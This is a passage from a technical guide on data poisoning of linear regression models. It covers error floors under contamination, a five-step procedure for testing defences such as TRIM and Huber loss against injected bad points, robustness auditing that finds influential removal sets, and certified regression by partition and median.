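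A more flexible model does not remove this minimum error either. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) finds that when the model can be any sufficiently smooth curve, the squared error still contains a term of order ε² that does not depend on how smooth the curve is.

If the features are known to be clean and the corrupted responses are chosen at random, the estimator that searches every feature direction lowers the floor very slowly as the data grow. The second term becomes σε/√log(Nε²/d + e), where e is about 2.718. With four features and 10% contamination, increasing the data from 10,000 points to a million reduces this term by only about a third.

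Comparing the two terms also shows how many bad points a dataset can contain before they become the main source of error. In Gao's results, this number is roughly √(Nd), ignoring constants. With four features, that is 200 points out of 10,000, or 2%, but only 2,000 out of a million, or 0.2%. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise, but a smaller share of poisoned points is then enough to cause most of the remaining error.

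## Testing a defence before relying on it

A defence that works well on one dataset can badly damage the fit on another, so whoever approves a regression trained on partly untrusted data should test the defence on those data. The reviewer should first write down the largest acceptable error, because it is easy to excuse a bad result after seeing it. For warfarin, the requirement could be a minimum share of patients whose predicted dose is within 20% of the right one. In the running example, suppose the clean MSE may rise from 0.25 to at most 0.5.

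### Step 1: list the sources and remove each one

The reviewer lists who supplied each record and groups sources that one attacker could control together, such as sensors of the same make. The largest group's share of the records becomes the planning rate, which is the poisoning rate that the defence must withstand.

Next, the reviewer should refit the model without each source in turn and see how far its predictions move. This can reveal bad points that mask one another, such as the two in Case B, if they came from the same source. Sources can also mask one another, so the reviewer should remove pairs and triples too. The 59 warfarin contributors make 1,711 pairs and 32,509 triples, few enough to test them all with linear regression.

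Removing a large source also discards genuine information, so a fair comparison is to remove the same number of records at random, several times. A source whose removal moves the fit much further than random removal does may be dishonest, or it may have unusual patients. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) examined a study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. In that study's Nightlights data, the records whose removal reversed the conclusion came from only a few countries and years.

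One reason to stop is that removing one source, or a group of sources that could plausibly collude, moves the predictions past the limit and nobody can check their records independently. Another is that a large share of the records have unknown origins.

### Step 2: measure the cost on clean data

The reviewer runs the defence on trusted records, with the settings intended for real use, and compares the results with those of ordinary least squares. If there are too few trusted records, the reviewer can instead simulate responses around a plausible line, although these will not reproduce every oddity of real data.

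Trimming can make a fit much less accurate. In the running example, discarding two clean points too many gives a clean MSE of 0.46, which is almost at the limit even before an attack. In large samples with Gaussian noise, a trimmed fit that keeps 80% of clean points is only as precise as least squares on 35% of them. Restoring the points near the fitted line and refitting, as FAST-LTS does, recovers much of the lost precision.

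Testing stops if the defence's error on clean data exceeds the limit, or if the defence adds more error than the planned attack would add to an undefended model.

### Step 3: shuffle the rows and vary the start

The reviewer shuffles the rows before every run because row order made the first TRIM tests look better than they should have. About 20 runs with different random starts will show whether the result depends on luck. Each run should record the fitted coefficients, the predictions for a fixed set of cases and the final training loss.

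Agreement between runs from different starts is weak evidence that the fit is right. In Case B, only one in 45 random starts leads TRIM to the correct line, so 20 random starts have a 64% chance of all giving a downward slope. The reviewer should therefore also try starts from very small samples and from a line fitted to trusted records. For Huber loss with a fixed threshold, comparing starts can reveal only programming errors, because the method reaches the same minimum from any start.

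Testing should stop if the predictions differ between runs by more than the limit, or if another start gives a lower training loss than the fit proposed for use. Rerunning until the answer looks right does not fix either problem.

### Step 4: inject bad points

The reviewer now adds bad points of several kinds, one kind at a time and then mixed, at random positions in the file.

| Kind | How to make it | Running example |
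|---|---|---|
| Vertical outlier | Copy a record with ordinary features and give it an extreme response | (4,14), (5,15) |
| Leverage point | Push the features to the ends of their allowed range and the response to the end further from the prediction | (20,0) twice |
| Low-residual point | Copy records from one end of the data, or move copies one noise standard deviation to the same side | (8,7.5) twice |
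| Coordinated group | Place several points on the same false line | (14,8.5), (16,9.5), (18,10.5), (20,11.5) |

Suitable poisoning rates for the test are 2%, 5%, 10%, the planning rate and one rate above it. To make bad points a fraction ρ of the combined dataset, the tester adds nρ/(1 − ρ) of them to the n existing points, so 1,000 records need 53 bad points for 5% and 250 for 20%. The reviewer measures the model's error on trusted records that the defence has not used.

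A real defender does not know the true poisoning rate or the error on clean test data, so neither may influence the defence's settings during the test. One person can inject the poisoned points while another, who does not know the rate, chooses the settings. Repeating the test with the assumed rate set to half the planning rate, and then to twice it, shows how much a wrong guess increases the error.

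A defence isn't ready to rely on if any kind of bad point pushes the error past the limit at or below the contamination rate planned for, or if the defence passes only when its user guesses that rate correctly.

### Step 5: compare with no defence, then attack the defence

The reviewer should compare every result with an undefended fit to the same data. The defence gain measures relative improvement, so the reviewer should also look at the absolute change. TRIM's slightly worse result in Case C may be acceptable because TRIM prevents much larger damage in Case A.

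The injected points in step 4 are not aimed at any particular defence. A real attacker may know which one is in use, so the reviewer should also search for points that defeat it. A simple search moves one bad point, reruns the whole defence, and keeps the move if the error on trusted records rises. On the house-price data, TRIM's reported time is 0.02 seconds per fit and RONI's is 16 seconds, so 100,000 trials would take about half an hour with TRIM and about 18 days with RONI.

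Suppose a separate check limits features in the running example to between 1 and 8 and responses to between 1.5 and 7.5. Against the two Flip points, (1,7.5) and (8,1.5), Huber loss with a threshold of 1 has a clean MSE of 0.40 and passes. If the attacker puts both points at (1,7.5) instead, the clean MSE rises to 0.51 and the defence fails. It still prevents most of the damage, since the undefended MSE is 2.87.

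The defence fails the test if the designed attack pushes the error past the limit, or if the defence does materially worse than no defence at any contamination rate the reviewer considers likely. A search that finds no damaging attack may have been too weak, so some methods are designed to prove that none exists.

### Robustness auditing

Robustness auditing measures the smallest number of data points whose removal would change a conclusion, for example by flipping the sign of a coefficient or shifting a prediction by a set amount. It works on data already collected and needs no simulated attack.

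An audit can also rule out some attacks. If the attacker added at most k points to clean data, removing those points restores the clean fit. A proof that removing up to k points never changes a coefficient's sign therefore shows that the attacker did not change it. The proof does not cover an attacker who altered or deleted genuine records.

Checking every subset takes too long. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that removing every possible set of four from 400 points would take more than 33 years at one second per fit. They use an approximation instead:

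1. Fit the model once, with a weight of 1 on every point.
2. Calculate each point's influence, the rate at which the coefficient changes as that point's weight changes.
3. Sort the points by influence, and add up the predicted changes from removing the most influential ones.
4. Stop when the total is large enough to change the conclusion.
5. Remove those points and refit.

Refitting without the set gives the true effect of removing it. If the conclusion changes, the result is fragile; if not, another set of the same size might still change it. In a Mexican microcredit trial, Broderick and colleagues found that removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit.

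### Why the approximation can miss groups

Adding up the influences of individual points ignores how removing one point changes the influence of the others. In Case B, the slope is −0.163. Under this approximation, removing every point that pulls the slope down would raise it by only 0.112, so no removal could make it positive. Removing just the two bad points actually raises it to 1. The approximation does rank those two points first, so a reviewer will discover the error by refitting without them instead of relying on the predicted total.

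Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, explain the gap with an exact formula. They first subtract from the feature and the response whatever the other variables predict. If x is then a point's adjusted feature and r its residual from the full fit, removing a set lowers the coefficient by

(sum of x × r over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points)

The numerator is a sum of each point's contribution, but removing points shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the effect of points with extreme features. The influence approximation keeps the denominator at its original size.

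Removing the most influential point, refitting and repeating is better, but it cannot reverse an early choice. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three. In a microcredit trial in Mongolia, this kind of search went wrong in one direction and never recovered. In most of their other datasets, it came close to the largest possible change, even when it chose a different set of points.

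Their own algorithm starts with a guess at the largest achievable change. It uses the guess to score every point, selects the k points with the highest scores and updates the guess from the formula. It repeats these steps until the selection stops changing. Selecting 100,000 points from a million observations took less than 0.2 seconds.

The result is exact only if the adjustment for other variables stays fixed. With one feature and an intercept, this means using the original averages even after removing points. In Case B, the algorithm selects the right pair of points but calculates the new slope as 0.17, while a full refit gives 1. A reviewer should therefore refit the whole model without the selected points.

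### Proving that no small set exists

An auditor can show that a regression is fragile by finding one set of points whose removal changes the result, but showing that it is robust requires ruling out every set of that size. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) relaxes the problem by letting the auditor remove part of a point's weight, but the running time still grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found that general optimisation software gives useful checks with a few features, but that ruling out small sets remained difficult with three or more.

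Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made certificates practical for much larger problems by calculating a guaranteed limit on the effect of removing any k points. Their first algorithm, ACRE, gives loose limits when the data contain categories coded as yes/no columns, because removing a few points can empty a small category and leave its coefficient undetermined. Their second algorithm, OHARE, handles these columns separately.

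The Nightlights regression has 3,895 observations and 209 coefficients, most of them for categorical variables. Earlier methods had found 110 observations, or 2.8%, whose removal reverses the main conclusion. OHARE proved in 25 seconds that removing up to 0.7% cannot reverse it, so the true minimum lies between those two figures. For one regression on a Mexican cash-transfer programme, the minimum is known exactly. Removing five of the 4,543 households reverses the sign, and no smaller set does.

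These certificates apply to ordinary least squares, not to a defended fit. The software handles about 30,000 observations and 1,000 features with less than 64 GB of memory. It stores three tables with a row and a column for every observation, so 100,000 observations would need about 240 GB. The certificates' bounds can be loose on badly behaved data, so a failed certificate does not show that a small damaging set exists.

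### What a fragile result means

A fragile result is not evidence of poisoning. Broderick and colleagues argue that fragility can arise without outliers or a wrong model when an effect is small compared with the noise. Azar and colleagues emphasise extreme responses and correlated records as other causes. Many of the influential households in the cash-transfer data reported consumption more than five standard deviations above the average.

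A formula from Azar and colleagues shows that removing the worst 1% of a large, perfectly Gaussian dataset can shift a coefficient by at least 0.04 times the ratio of the noise to the feature's spread. In a dataset of 10,000 points, removing 100 carefully chosen points can therefore shift the coefficient by about four standard errors, enough to reverse many results that researchers would call highly significant. If removing only five points reverses a result, extreme values or a small effect are more likely explanations.

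Huber loss helped in most of the cash-transfer regressions. In one with 3,769 households, the number of removals needed to reverse the sign of the estimated effect rose from 21 to 124. In the regression that had needed only five, the number did not change, but that effect had not been statistically significant to begin with. These numbers come from a step-by-step search, so smaller sets of removals might also reverse the sign.

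*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) proposes a formal test of whether a set's influence is larger than ordinary sampling variation would produce. Even an unusually influential set may be genuine, so the reviewer still has to inspect the records. The audit should delay deployment if a set no larger than the planning rate changes the decision and its records share a source that nobody can verify.

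### Certified regression by partition and median

An alternative is to build the guarantee into the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, split the training data into an odd number, T, of separate blocks and train one model on each. The final prediction is the median of the models' predictions. Adding or deleting one record affects only one block, so it can change only one of the T predictions, however extreme the record is.

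Suppose that five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for a new case, and that a prediction above 5.4 would be harmful. The median is 4. If an attacker corrupts the first model so that it predicts 1,000, the median becomes 5, which is still safe. Corrupting the second model as well raises it to 6. The guarantee therefore covers one added or deleted record. In general, the number of changes it covers is

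R = (number of predictions at or below the limit) − (T + 1)/2

which gives 4 − 3 = 1 here. A lower limit works the same way, and a prediction with both limits has the smaller of the two guarantees. Replacing a record counts as two changes, because the deleted and added records may belong to different blocks.

Each record's block must depend only on the record itself. If it depended on the row number, inserting one record at the top could move every other record to a different block, and the guarantee would fail. The reviewer can also put all of a source's records in the same block, so that the guarantee covers a number of dishonest sources instead of a number of bad records. However, models trained on data from different hospitals may disagree for legitimate reasons.

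The guarantee requires more models as contamination rises, because T models can tolerate at most (T − 1)/2 changes. Covering 10 bad records among 1,000 takes at least 21 models, each trained on about 48 records. Covering 200 would take 401 models, each trained on two or three records. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) objects to such methods in general because they may need thousands of models and far more data than a single model.

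Hammoudeh and Lowd tested several versions on five regression datasets. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, their strongest combination of models guaranteed that half of the test predictions would stay within 15% of the true price if any 1% of the training records were deleted. Because the guarantee covers deletions from the received data, it also covers an attacker who only added records. Smaller blocks made the individual models less accurate, and the highest share of predictions that could be certified fell by up to 28%.

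Other researchers certify the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates valid but possibly loose limits on what poisoning can do to a model trained in small steps. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculate exact limits by putting the attack, the training and the test into one optimisation problem, but they managed this only for small linear models. Their guarantee holds for only one starting point and one order of the data.

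Most certificates assume that the attacker acts once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) points out that an attacker who can watch a model learn and respond with new data may do more damage. A model that retrains on incoming records therefore needs either a certificate designed for that setting or a review of each new batch.

### Official guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST guide cited in the first section, is voluntary, and one of the researchers who introduced TRIM co-wrote it. According to the guide, sanitisation assumes that poisoned samples typically look different from the rest. The low-residual points in step 4 test that assumption.

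In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and international partners issued *AI Data Security*. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data that change over time, and the first of its ten steps is to verify the data sources.
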